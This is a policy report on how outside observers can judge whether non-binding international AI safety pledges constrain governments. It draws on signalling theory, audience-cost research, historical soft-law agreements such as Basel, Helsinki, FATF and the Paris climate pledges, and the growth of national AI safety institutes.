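Even a signal that perfectly separates sincere signatories from insincere ones can't establish that a promise constrains them, because a sincere promise can still be performative. An assessor also has to ask whether the promise's cost depends on what the signatory does next.

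### Four kinds of cost

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands, according to Reiter's introductory chapter *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished this from sinking costs, which means bearing a cost in advance. Quek derived two more mechanisms by considering when the signatory bears the cost and whether the amount depends on the signatory keeping its word.

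| | Same cost either way | Cost depends on keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, looked for AI examples of all four in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*.

A signatory ties its hands when it sets up a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its promise. The usual example is a leader who makes a public promise and would lose votes by breaking it. CSET's AI examples include public commitments to test and evaluate models. A government that carries out the tests suffers no political penalty.

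A sunk cost is one that a signatory pays now and can't recover, whatever it does later. The standard example is mobilizing troops, although Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization also ties hands because it improves the chance of winning a war. In AI, a government might build an expensive testing facility. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, but they fit less well because companies bear much of the cost and a later government can repeal them.

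Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not the signatory keeps its promise. One example is the money the United States spends to maintain nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year per base. CSET's AI examples are continuing to verify AI systems and tracking how data centers use AI chips. A government may stop paying, so Quek suggests that some installment costs need support from another mechanism, such as tying hands.

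A reducible cost is one that a signatory bears now but can partly recover by doing what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money at once but will suffer less if it carries out a threat to go to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek counts those preparations as a reducible cost and notes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received the report just before he proposed a peaceful settlement.

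One of CSET's AI examples of reducible costs is investment in models that people can interpret more easily. This example fits only if the investment pays off better for a developer that keeps its promise. If interpretable models sell better, the developer recovers its money whether or not it keeps its promise. A clearer example would be a $100 million deposit that a developer gets back after passing a series of agreed inspections.

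Sunk and installment costs can reveal what a signatory wants, but they don't give it a new reason to keep its word, because they are the same whether or not it does. Tied hands and reducible costs do give it a new reason, so they can make a promise substantive even for a signatory that would otherwise prefer to break it.

One act often combines several kinds of cost. If a government opens a national testing laboratory, the building is a sunk cost and the salaries are installment costs. The prime minister's speech at the opening may also tie the government's hands. An assessor should look at these separately, since the building will remain even if a later government dismisses the staff.

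### How observers respond to each kind

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. They all read about a country that threatened war over territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one mechanism and a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to 10, and asked how likely the country was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average answers, from 0 ("very unlikely") to 6 ("very likely").

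| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs and tied hands, people found a high-cost threat more credible than a costless one, but a low-cost threat was no more credible than a costless one. With installment costs, the high-cost threat was not reliably more credible than the costless one, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only with reducible costs was the low-cost threat more credible than the costless one and the high-cost threat more credible still.

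All four numbers in the first column are for a threat that cost nothing, yet they range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have moved the answers by more than a point, so comparing numbers within a row is safer than comparing them within a column.

These respondents were judging an invented military threat, which is very different from a foreign ministry judging an AI pledge. Still, the result for low costs suggests that a government making a token contribution to AI testing may get no more credit than one that contributes nothing. Fearon's earlier explanation was that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender is unwilling to pay for a stronger one.

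### Do audiences punish broken promises?

AI declarations rarely contain penalties, so they mostly rely on tying leaders' hands. How strongly they bind depends on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public promise.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran experiments within opinion surveys. Some respondents read about a president who threatened to use force and then backed down, and others about a president who stayed out from the beginning. The country ended up in the same position either way, but respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the threat, across a wide range of conditions. Party loyalty may not protect a leader from this disapproval. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump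 equally for an empty threat.

*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) noted that Tomz had not compared the size of this penalty with the costs of going to war. Leaders will keep an unwelcome promise only if breaking it would hurt them more. A small fall in approval would probably not stop a government from dropping an AI testing rule that it thought was costing the economy billions.

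The historical evidence for domestic audience costs is weaker than the surveys suggest. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard studied crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which these costs played a significant part. Leaders usually avoided threats clear enough to trap them. If they backed down, they could argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that some minor measure had fulfilled the threat. The public also cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it was consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, cited by Quek, reached a similar conclusion.

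Selection may explain part of this. If leaders avoid threats that would be damaging to abandon, historians will rarely see a leader suffer that damage. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that bluffing is bad policy.

AI safety commitments are also usually promises of restraint, while most of this research concerns threats. Experiments on promises to stay out of a conflict have had mixed results. Jack Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who broke such a promise, but a replication published in 2023 did not find the same effect.

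Quek lists several studies since 2008 suggesting that audience costs also exist in authoritarian countries. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that citizens need a free press to find out how a leader's foreign policy turned out. This might seem to lower audience costs for autocrats, but an autocrat may depend on generals or party officials who can find out without a free press.

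An audience cost works as a signal only if foreigners know about it. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments did not interpret democratic threats the way the theory assumes. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) reports a more favorable result from a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans. People in a threatened country expected the other country's leader to be punished at home for backing down, and they did not seem to expect harsher punishment in a democracy. But the respondents were ordinary citizens of a democracy, and officials in Beijing may judge an American promise differently.

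### Who would notice a broken AI pledge?

Audience-cost arguments depend on citizens being able to see when their government breaks an international commitment, as Bearce and Cook (2015) point out. Voters can usually tell whether troops went to war, but very few would notice that a government had failed to adopt a standardized format for AI evaluations. The Paris Declaration has no deadlines, so journalists have no missed date to report. Voters would find it even harder to hold leaders to an understanding with no published text, such as the one between Trump and Xi.

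Suppose a leader would lose 50 units of support if everyone knew about a broken AI pledge and cared about it. If there is a 10% chance that the press covers the story prominently, and a 20% chance that voters then hold it against the leader, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 50, or 1 unit. A leader who could gain 5 units by breaking the pledge would do so. A serious accident could change this calculation quickly, because journalists would look up what the government had promised.

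Allies are better placed than voters to notice a breach. If two governments have agreed to exchange the results of model tests, each will know when the other stops sending them and can withhold its own. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) cites research by LeVeck and Neil Narang, which found that states that broke their alliance obligations had more difficulty forming alliances later. Partners in an AI agreement might react the same way, although they may tolerate a lot from a country whose AI developers they depend on.

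### Leaders who expect to break their promise

Hafner-Burton and colleagues also tested whether policymakers are willing to make promises that their country may not keep. They recruited 95 Americans with an average of 22 years' experience, including former members of Congress, senior trade officials and business executives. Each read about a trade agreement and said how likely they would be to sign it, on a five-point scale. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, while the others read that the agreement had no formal penalties. The researchers then told everyone there was a 50% chance that the United States would be unable to comply, and asked again.

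Willingness to sign fell by an average of 0.74 points, or roughly 15 percentage points. At first, most participants put their chance of signing above 60%, but afterwards most put it at 60% or lower. The fall was about 3 percentage points larger when the treaty had penalties, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who were more willing to wait for a larger sum of money reacted more strongly to the risk of default. This fits the idea that they worried about slow consequences such as a damaged reputation, but the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers could not assign patience at random.

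This is encouraging for non-binding AI agreements, because it suggests that officials think even an unenforceable promise has consequences. But the researchers had reminded all participants that failing to comply could damage their country's credibility, so the experiment does not show whether they would have worried about this unprompted. Leaders also sometimes sign despite such doubts. Hafner-Burton and colleagues give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States signed without any politically realistic plan for making the required emissions cuts.

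An official who dislikes making false promises can negotiate a promise that is almost impossible to break, like the two in the New Delhi declaration. A signature is better evidence that the signatory intends to comply when the text is precise enough to be violated.

### Promises about very powerful AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four mechanisms to an extreme case. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it can't, a rival might attack before the United States acquires that AI.

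Sunk costs do a poor job here of distinguishing a restrained American government from an aggressive one. Either would want to avoid an attack, but the aggressive one would gain more from being believed, because it would also get the chance to dominate its rivals. It would therefore accept at least as large a sunk cost to look harmless, as in the earlier example where being believed was worth 50 to the insincere. Installment costs have the same weakness.

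Tying hands may not be enough either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. A state with overwhelming power might also stop caring about its reputation abroad.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Deciding how many chips to send would be hard, because a loss that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. An aggressive United States might also use its new power to take the chips back.

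Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A costly signal may reveal what today's leaders want, but the next government may want something else, and so may the same leaders once they have more power. More ordinary pledges have the same problem. A developer that is behind its competitors can sincerely promise to release models cautiously, then change its mind when it takes the lead.

Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure whether AI could give one country such an advantage, or whether the United States would acquire it or misuse it. In that case, several modest U.S. measures together might make them confident enough not to attack, even if some doubt remained.

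Rivals also have to see a signal and interpret it correctly. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, but Patell and Guest note that foreign governments might not see that record. Stricter oversight of secret AI-derived weapons might reassure rivals, or it might convince them that such weapons were being developed. CSET warns that governments can misread signals, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Signatories may also have to choose between being open enough to be believed and protecting security or privacy.

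Some costs are weak evidence that a promise constrains the signatory, because the signatory would have paid them anyway. Patell and Guest give the example of research on making AI models follow their developers' published rules. This research takes time and money, but developers and governments want models to follow those rules whether or not they have promised restraint. An assessor should therefore count only the spending beyond *B*, the amount the signatory would have spent without the promise.

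### Costs an outside observer can look for

These mechanisms suggest four indicators. Each is stronger evidence when the burden would be harder for an insincere signatory to bear, and weaker when the signatory had other reasons to accept it.

| Indicator | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | New money for promised work, taken from another program | Existing funds under a new name |
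| Options given up | A developer holds back a finished model because it failed a promised test | A developer renounces something it never planned to do |
| Outsiders let in | Evaluators choose their own tests and can publish without permission | The developer chooses the tests and approves the report |
| Political capital staked | A leader overrules a powerful ministry or industry to keep the promise | A leader makes a speech to people who already agree |

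Money is the easiest of these costs to count, but it is often a poor way to tell sincere signatories from insincere ones, because the expense is the same for both. Spending is more informative when it makes a breach harder, for example by paying for inspectors who will stay in their jobs after the summit.

When a signatory gives up an option, the observer should check that it was valuable and that the signatory can't quietly take it back. A developer that delays a model by a month may only have been fixing a fault. The delay is better evidence of constraint if the developer had already announced a release date, a competitor was about to launch a similar product, and the developer published the test result that caused the delay.

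Political capital is harder to measure, but disputes leave traces in parliamentary debates, resignations and lobbying records. A leader also risks more by naming a date and a measurable result, because opponents can quote the promise later.

Giving independent evaluators access comes closest to satisfying *S* < *V* < *I*. A developer that runs the tests it promised loses some time and privacy, while one that skips the tests risks exposure. The whistleblower channels in the Paris Declaration could work similarly if employees trust them. They would cost a government little to run, and an honest developer would have little to fear, but a developer that was breaking its promises could no longer count on its staff to stay silent.

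## When non-binding agreements changed behavior

A government that breaks one of today's AI declarations faces no legal penalty, and few voters would notice. Some earlier agreements with no more legal force still changed what governments did, while others had almost no effect. Researchers have studied several of these agreements closely, so an assessor can check what the more successful ones had in common before deciding what to expect from an AI agreement.

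### Five ways a non-binding text can work

A non-binding agreement can change behavior by giving its parties a common standard. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2012), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, explain that some kinds of cooperation are much harder to sustain than others. Delaying a finished AI model for safety tests may be one of the harder kinds, because each developer is tempted to cheat, like the states in Downs and colleagues' tariff example. Choosing a format for test results is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Two AI safety institutes may not mind which format they use, as long as each can read the other's files. Once a declaration names a format, neither institute gains by using a different one, so no threat is needed to make them comply.

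People inside a country can also use an international agreement to press their government to keep its promises. Simmons argued that ratified treaties work this way. Judges usually can't enforce a declaration, but protesters and opposition politicians can still cite it against the government.

Some agreements change behavior by influencing officials. If leaders agree to meet again in two years, someone in each government has to prepare for the meeting and find progress to report, so that person's job comes to depend on the agreement. Officials who work together in international organizations may also adopt shared norms, although Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that this depends on how long and how intensively they deal with one another. Follow-up meetings also let governments see which of their peers are lagging.

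Finally, private companies such as banks, insurers and large buyers may use a non-binding international standard to decide whom to deal with. Losing their business may hurt a country more than diplomatic criticism would.

### Capital rules for banks

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners would lose before its depositors lost anything. In the 1980s, supervisors worried that international banks held too little of it, but a country that raised its requirements alone would have put its banks at a disadvantage. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from twelve countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The committee could not make law, but its members put the standard into their national rules and kept meeting to discuss how it was working. More than 100 countries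 eventually adopted it.

Among major banks in the committee's countries, the average ratio rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a 1999 review for the committee by Patricia Jackson and colleagues. The average was above 8% from the start, so the standard directly required only the weaker banks to change. Banks also faced market pressure to become stronger in those years, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish conclusively how much of the rise the standard had caused.

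The ratio could also improve without any new capital. Under the 1988 rules, a loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and a bond from a rich country's government at zero. Suppose a bank has $12 million of capital and $100 million in each of the three. Its risk-weighted assets are 100 + 50 + 0, or $150 million, and its ratio is 12/150, or 8%. If it moves $50 million from company loans into government bonds, its risk-weighted assets fall to $100 million and its ratio rises to 12%. Its portfolio is safer by the committee's measure, but it still has only $12 million of capital. Similarly, an AI developer could raise the share of its releases that pass outside tests by calling some that don't pass "updates" and leaving them out of the count.

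Coordination only partly explains Basel's success. In January 1987, American and British regulators had announced a joint standard. Foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York or London had reason to fear they would have to meet it, which gave other governments a strong incentive to agree on a shared version.

### A promise that dissidents could quote

Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. Soviet leaders mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. In return, they promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion. Soviet newspapers printed the Act in full.

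In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record violations of the Helsinki Final Act and report them to the signatory governments. Similar groups soon formed elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 quoted the Final Act in their founding statement. The signatories had also agreed to hold follow-up meetings, which took place in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna between 1977 and 1989. Western delegations used these meetings to raise cases that dissidents had documented.

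For years the Soviet government responded with more repression. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labor camp, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. An assessor writing that year could reasonably have called the human-rights promise a failure. But by the time the Vienna meeting ended in January 1989, the Soviet Union had released many political prisoners and stopped jamming Western radio stations.

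The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in his 2001 book *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act contributed to this change and to the fall of communism by giving the opposition a common language and Western governments a reason to keep raising the subject. The main rival explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 with a failing economy, wanted reform at home and better relations with the West. Charter 77 also cited two legally binding UN covenants that had recently taken effect in Czechoslovakia, so its campaign did not depend on the Final Act alone. There is good evidence that the Final Act changed how dissidents organized and what diplomats discussed, but how much it contributed to the later reforms is much less certain.

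### Nuclear material with a date attached

Between 2010 and 2016, leaders from about 50 countries met at four Nuclear Security Summits, which aimed to keep terrorists from getting material for a bomb. The joint statements were voluntary and general, but the hosts encouraged each leader to bring a specific national pledge, and governments appointed senior officials to prepare for each summit.

At the first Nuclear Security Summit, in April 2010, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next one. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before the second summit, in Seoul. Thirty countries made 67 pledges in 2010, and two American research groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, judged that they had fulfilled about 80% by the second summit. At the final summit, President Barack Obama said that countries had together removed or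 secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for over 150 weapons.

The 80% figure measures compliance with pledges that countries chose themselves, and some had promised work that was already under way. The United States had been removing weapons-usable material from other countries for years, and it usually paid much of the cost. It also promised Ukraine a new research facility. A better test is whether removals accelerated. More than 50 countries held weapons-usable material in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, counted 32 in 2012 and 24 in 2016. The number fell by about one a year over the first two decades and about two a year from 2012 to 2016, which was most of the summit period.

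That is consistent with the summits having had an effect, but Obama had also made the removals a priority and found money for them, so it is hard to tell how much the summits themselves contributed. Ukraine's timing is more specific evidence of their effect. The summits probably changed when some countries acted, and perhaps whether a few of them did.

The material removed was only about 0.2% of the world's stock, most of which was in military programs that the summits hardly affected. But the removed material came from places where theft was a particular concern, such as civilian research reactors, so removing it may have reduced risk more than its weight suggests.

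### A list that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. The recommendations are not legally binding, but teams of experts visit countries and rate how well each one follows them. Since 2010, FATF has regularly published a list of countries that fall short.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that banks do most of the enforcing. Regulators fine banks that fail to check their customers, so banks look for simple signs that a customer is risky, and one of these is the customer's country. In a later talk about her book on the subject, Morse described the steps that follow a country's listing. Foreign banks examine payments from the country more closely or stop doing business there. Local banks and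 companies face delays and higher costs, so they press their own government to pass the missing laws, even though banks normally resist regulation.

About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them roughly six years later. Morse found that almost all the countries that the Financial Action Task Force listed for weak rules adopted such a law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Selection can't easily explain the difference, because none of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, while about 20% of those never listed did. Legal obligation can't explain it either. In 2001 the UN Security Council required every state to criminalize terrorist financing, and most still lacked a strong law eight years later.

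It is less clear that listed countries suffer the financial harm they fear. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a large fall in capital inflows to countries on the "grey list", the milder of the two lists. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) focused on the period around when a listing was published, to separate its effect from changes banks had made in advance. It found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP and recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list.

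Other estimates are close to zero. Morse's figure, a 14% fall in lending by foreign banks, came from the ten listed countries with complete data. Across all 47 countries listed in the period, the fall is only about 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Banks also have many other lists and can buy detailed information about individual customers, so this list may influence them less than governments think.

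Governments may change their laws because they expect to lose money otherwise, whether or not they would. The threat of a financial loss can therefore constrain a government before any loss occurs, though the effect may not last if governments learn that the threat is empty.

A country can also pass a law without reducing crime. Morse noted that there is little good data on money laundering. Terrorist attacks became less frequent after countries adopted strong laws, but those countries may have been fighting terrorism in other ways at the same time. The list has harmed bystanders too. When banks avoid a whole country, its poorer residents can lose access to basic financial services, and for a time Vanuatu and Nauru could hardly find a foreign bank willing to deal with them.

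### A code that recruiters had not heard of

In 2010 the 193 members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers. It discourages rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from countries with severe shortages. Each government was supposed to name an authority to report on the country's progress every three years by answering a standard questionnaire.

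In the first round of reports, in 2012, only 37 governments said they had taken steps to carry out the WHO code on the international recruitment of health workers. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* (Tam, Edge and Hoffman, 2016) then surveyed people who recruited, regulated or studied health workers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about what had changed in four years. Of the 44 who answered, 18 were largely unaware of the code, and only four expected any change in policy or regulation because of it. A survey eleven months after the code's adoption had produced similar answers.

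This evidence is somewhat weak, since only 11% of the people contacted replied and most questions were about impressions. But people who knew and cared about the code were probably more likely to reply, so awareness among the rest may have been even lower. Other figures also show little sign of success. In 2013, the number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa who worked in the United States was still growing by 5.4% a year.

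Respondents said that their countries needed the workers and that nothing happened to those who ignored the code. Some also said that earlier agreements already covered the problem. Britain's own code, introduced in 2001, barred the National Health Service from actively recruiting in poor countries. Recruitment agencies had an obvious reason to learn the rules, because breaking them could mean losing the right to supply staff to the service, Britain's largest employer. The share of new doctors in Britain who had trained abroad fell from 74.7% in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007. Tam and colleagues caution that many things affect migration, so the British code may not have been the main cause.

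The WHO code had some minor uses. One British respondent said it helped departments work together on monitoring the national code, and an American said it lent legitimacy to groups campaigning against unethical recruitment. An assessor who looked only for new laws would miss effects like these, although they fall well short of what the code was supposed to achieve.

### Climate pledges

The 2015 Paris climate agreement is a treaty that requires countries to submit emissions targets and report on their progress, but each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Supporters of this design argue that binding targets would have made governments promise less or stay out, as Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate* explains. The worry is that governments will promise a lot and do little.

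According to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*, David Victor and two colleagues asked more than 800 diplomats and scientists with long experience of climate negotiations to rate how ambitious each country's pledge was for its economic strength, and how likely the country was to keep it. The experts rated the most ambitious pledges as the most credible too. Europe ranked highest on both measures, while the United States and Brazil ranked last for credibility. Stable, capable government institutions explained more of the differences in ratings than a country's wealth or its exposure to climate damage.

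The survey measured what experts expected. They may have rated their own governments too generously, even though the researchers promised them anonymity. Their low rating of the United States now looks justified, since the country has left the agreement.

A credible pledge may also have no effect. Experts thought China would meet its target, and UC San Diego gives the country's economic downturn as one reason. If a country's emissions fall because its factories are idle, it can meet its target even if the pledge didn't change its behavior. Experts said governments outside the rich world were acting largely to reduce air pollution or promote growth, which they might have done without any agreement.

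The overall results are modest. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that current policies would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and that meeting every target for 2030 and 2035 would reduce this only to 2.6°C. Together, the targets therefore require little more than governments are already doing, and some are weaker than what existing policies will deliver. They also fall far short of the agreement's goals. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of a UN text, the latest pledges would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035, but a 45% cut is needed for warming to peak below 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C.

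This doesn't prove that the agreement failed, because governments may have adopted some of their current policies in response to earlier pledges. The same UN text cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and adds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheaper technology could also explain part of the progress, but pledges may have helped lower its price by persuading investors that demand would last.

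### What the successes shared

| Agreement | Repeated forum | Named task | Outside information | Someone able to impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel capital standard | Yes | 8% by the end of 1992 | Supervisors' and banks' figures | National supervisors |
| Helsinki Final Act | Yes | Mostly general | Dissidents' reports | Western governments, to a limited extent |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Yes, until 2016 | A shipment by a date | Other countries handled the shipments | Hardly anyone |
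| Financial Action Task Force | Yes | Specific laws to pass | Visits by outside experts | Banks |
| WHO recruitment code | Reports every three years | Mostly general | Almost none | Nobody |
| Paris climate pledges | Yes | A national target | Independent trackers | Hardly anyone |

Six well-known cases can't show which column matters most. The nuclear summits had some success with almost no penalties, perhaps because the United States offered money and help, and because removing a few kilograms of uranium did not threaten an important industry. Cutting emissions does threaten important industries, and progress on the climate pledges has stalled even though they have a forum, targets and independent observers. On this evidence, scrutiny from peers may be enough when a task requires little sacrifice, but tasks that require more seem to need somebody who can impose serious consequences for failure.

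For an AI declaration, these features suggest five indicators.

| Look for | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A forum that returns to old promises | Each government reports on what it promised last time | A new host chooses a new theme |
| A named task | A ministry will open a whistleblower channel by a set date | Signatories will strengthen cooperation |
| Outside information | Independent groups publish their own findings on each signatory | Signatories answer a questionnaire about themselves |
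| Someone able to impose a cost | Insurers or government buyers refuse to deal with developers that fail | Campaigners express disappointment |
| People who know the text | Staff who test or buy AI models can describe what it requires | Only the foreign ministry has read it |

The last indicator comes from the WHO survey and is easy to check. An assessor could call twenty people who buy AI systems for government departments and ask whether the declaration has affected their work.

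Copying the FATF list for AI would be harder. Banks paid attention to the list because regulators were already fining them for dealing with the wrong customers. An insurer or cloud company would need a similar reason to care about a list of unsafe AI developers. The FATF list puts the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks. Morse noted that Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, adopted comprehensive laws more slowly than many listed countries. Shutting the United States or China out of AI markets would be much harder than cutting a small economy off from banking.

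### Does soft law delay binding rules or prepare them?

Critics of voluntary agreements argue that they reduce pressure for regulation. A minister who has just announced a pledge can tell parliament that the problem is being dealt with, and an industry can ask for time to show that the pledge works. The best evidence comes from experiments that Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz published in 2019. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies that had voluntarily agreed to modest environmental measures. All three groups became less inclined to seek stricter regulation, especially if every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured survey answers about company pledges, so the effect on actual legislation may be smaller, and so may the effect of declarations between governments. But AI declarations increasingly include company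 pledges, and there are so few frontier developers that all of them could easily sign.

Supporters reply that a voluntary text gives lawmakers a starting point. In 1989, two UN agencies set up a voluntary system under which countries could refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals. Governments turned it into a treaty in 1998, which came into force in 2004. The nuclear summits repeatedly urged countries to ratify stricter rules on protecting nuclear material, and those rules took effect a month after the last summit. Lawmakers have also written some AI pledges into national law.

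A voluntary text can be especially useful after a disaster. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding guidelines on reporting radioactive releases. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 created the political will for a binding convention on early notification, and governments agreed on one in only five months because negotiators could use the guidelines as a draft. An AI declaration with clear wording on incident reporting might serve the same purpose, but one that only recognizes the value of reporting would leave most of the drafting still to do.

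These examples may have their own selection effect, because people remember the guidelines that became treaties and forget the rest. Nobody has a full count of the voluntary agreements that had no effect, or of the laws that voluntary agreements delayed.

Critics of non-binding agreements also tend to overlook that a binding rule might have demanded less and that governments might not have obeyed it. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015) observes that states often reserve their bolder promises for non-binding texts, a trade-off that Raustiala also described. The International Health Regulations legally required countries to develop basic abilities to detect and respond to disease outbreaks by 2012, but 81 countries asked for a second extension in 2014, and another 48 did not report where they stood.

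A non-binding declaration can delay binding rules or make them easier to pass, and both can happen in the same country, so an assessor should look at how people use the declaration once a bill is under discussion. If ministers or developers cite it as a reason to wait, it is probably causing delay. If the drafters copy its definitions and the companies that signed it don't object, it has probably helped the bill.

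## Following the promise into national law, budgets and agencies

A summit promise usually reaches AI developers through a national government. A minister has to take charge of it, a finance ministry has to pay for it, and officials have to hire people and perhaps ask parliament for new powers. A government that has lost interest can stop at any of these steps, but each step leaves records that outsiders can find.

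In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments agreed to develop public-sector capability for dealing with frontier AI. The most visible result is AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several countries founded one within about a year, so an assessor can compare what each government did afterward.

### Six records to look for

| Step | What to look for | When silence starts to count |
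|---|---|---|
| Responsible ministry | A named minister or department | After 3 months |
| Budget line | An amount, a period and a named program | After the next full budget |
| Staff | Job advertisements, then a head count | After 12 months |
| First output | A test report, a standard or guidance | After 18 months |
| Legal powers | A draft bill or regulation | After 2 years |
| Renewal | New money, especially from a new government | When the first grant ends |

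These waiting times are rules of thumb based on how long similar steps have taken. Canada announced money for an AI safety institute in April 2024, South Korea announced an institute at its own summit that May, and both opened in November. The US institute, announced in the week of the Bletchley summit, signed its first testing agreements with developers nine months later. Timelines for laws vary much more. California's legislature passed its frontier AI law about nine months after a senator introduced the bill, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If a government has not passed a law after two years, that is therefore weak evidence that it isn't following through, though it is more worrying if no draft exists.

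To see why waiting matters, suppose 100 governments make the same promise and 50 of them will eventually keep it. After one month, 10 of those 50 have named a responsible ministry, and so have 2 of the others. Of the 88 that have not named one, 40 (45%) will still keep the promise, so an assessor learns almost nothing from the lack of a named ministry. After a year, 45 of the 50 have named a ministry, and so have 10 of the others. Of the 45 governments that still have not, only 5 (11%) will keep the promise.

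### The British institute, step by step

Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has passed five of the six steps. The technology ministry was responsible for it at first. The institute published its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and testers in other countries now use it. The British AI minister said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the institute employed over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026).

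The government has also renewed the institute's funding, giving it an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour one extended it, which suggests that it no longer depends on the politicians who wanted the summit. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cited another £500 million in the budget, but that figure also covers cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. An assessor should therefore use the £120 million figure and find out how many years it covers.

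The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, following work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

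This is good evidence that Britain built the institute it promised at Bletchley, but weaker evidence that the declaration caused it to. The government had announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI in April 2023, before announcing the summit, and that task force became the institute. The summit probably affected the timing and made the institute harder to close.

### Comparing the institutes

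| Body | Founding | Money | Staff | Access to models before release | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023, at the Bletchley summit | About $80 million a year before the latest increase | Over 100 technical experts | Yes, voluntary | None |
| US center | Announced November 2023, in the week of Bletchley | $10 million a year | A small team | Yes, voluntary, from five developers | None |
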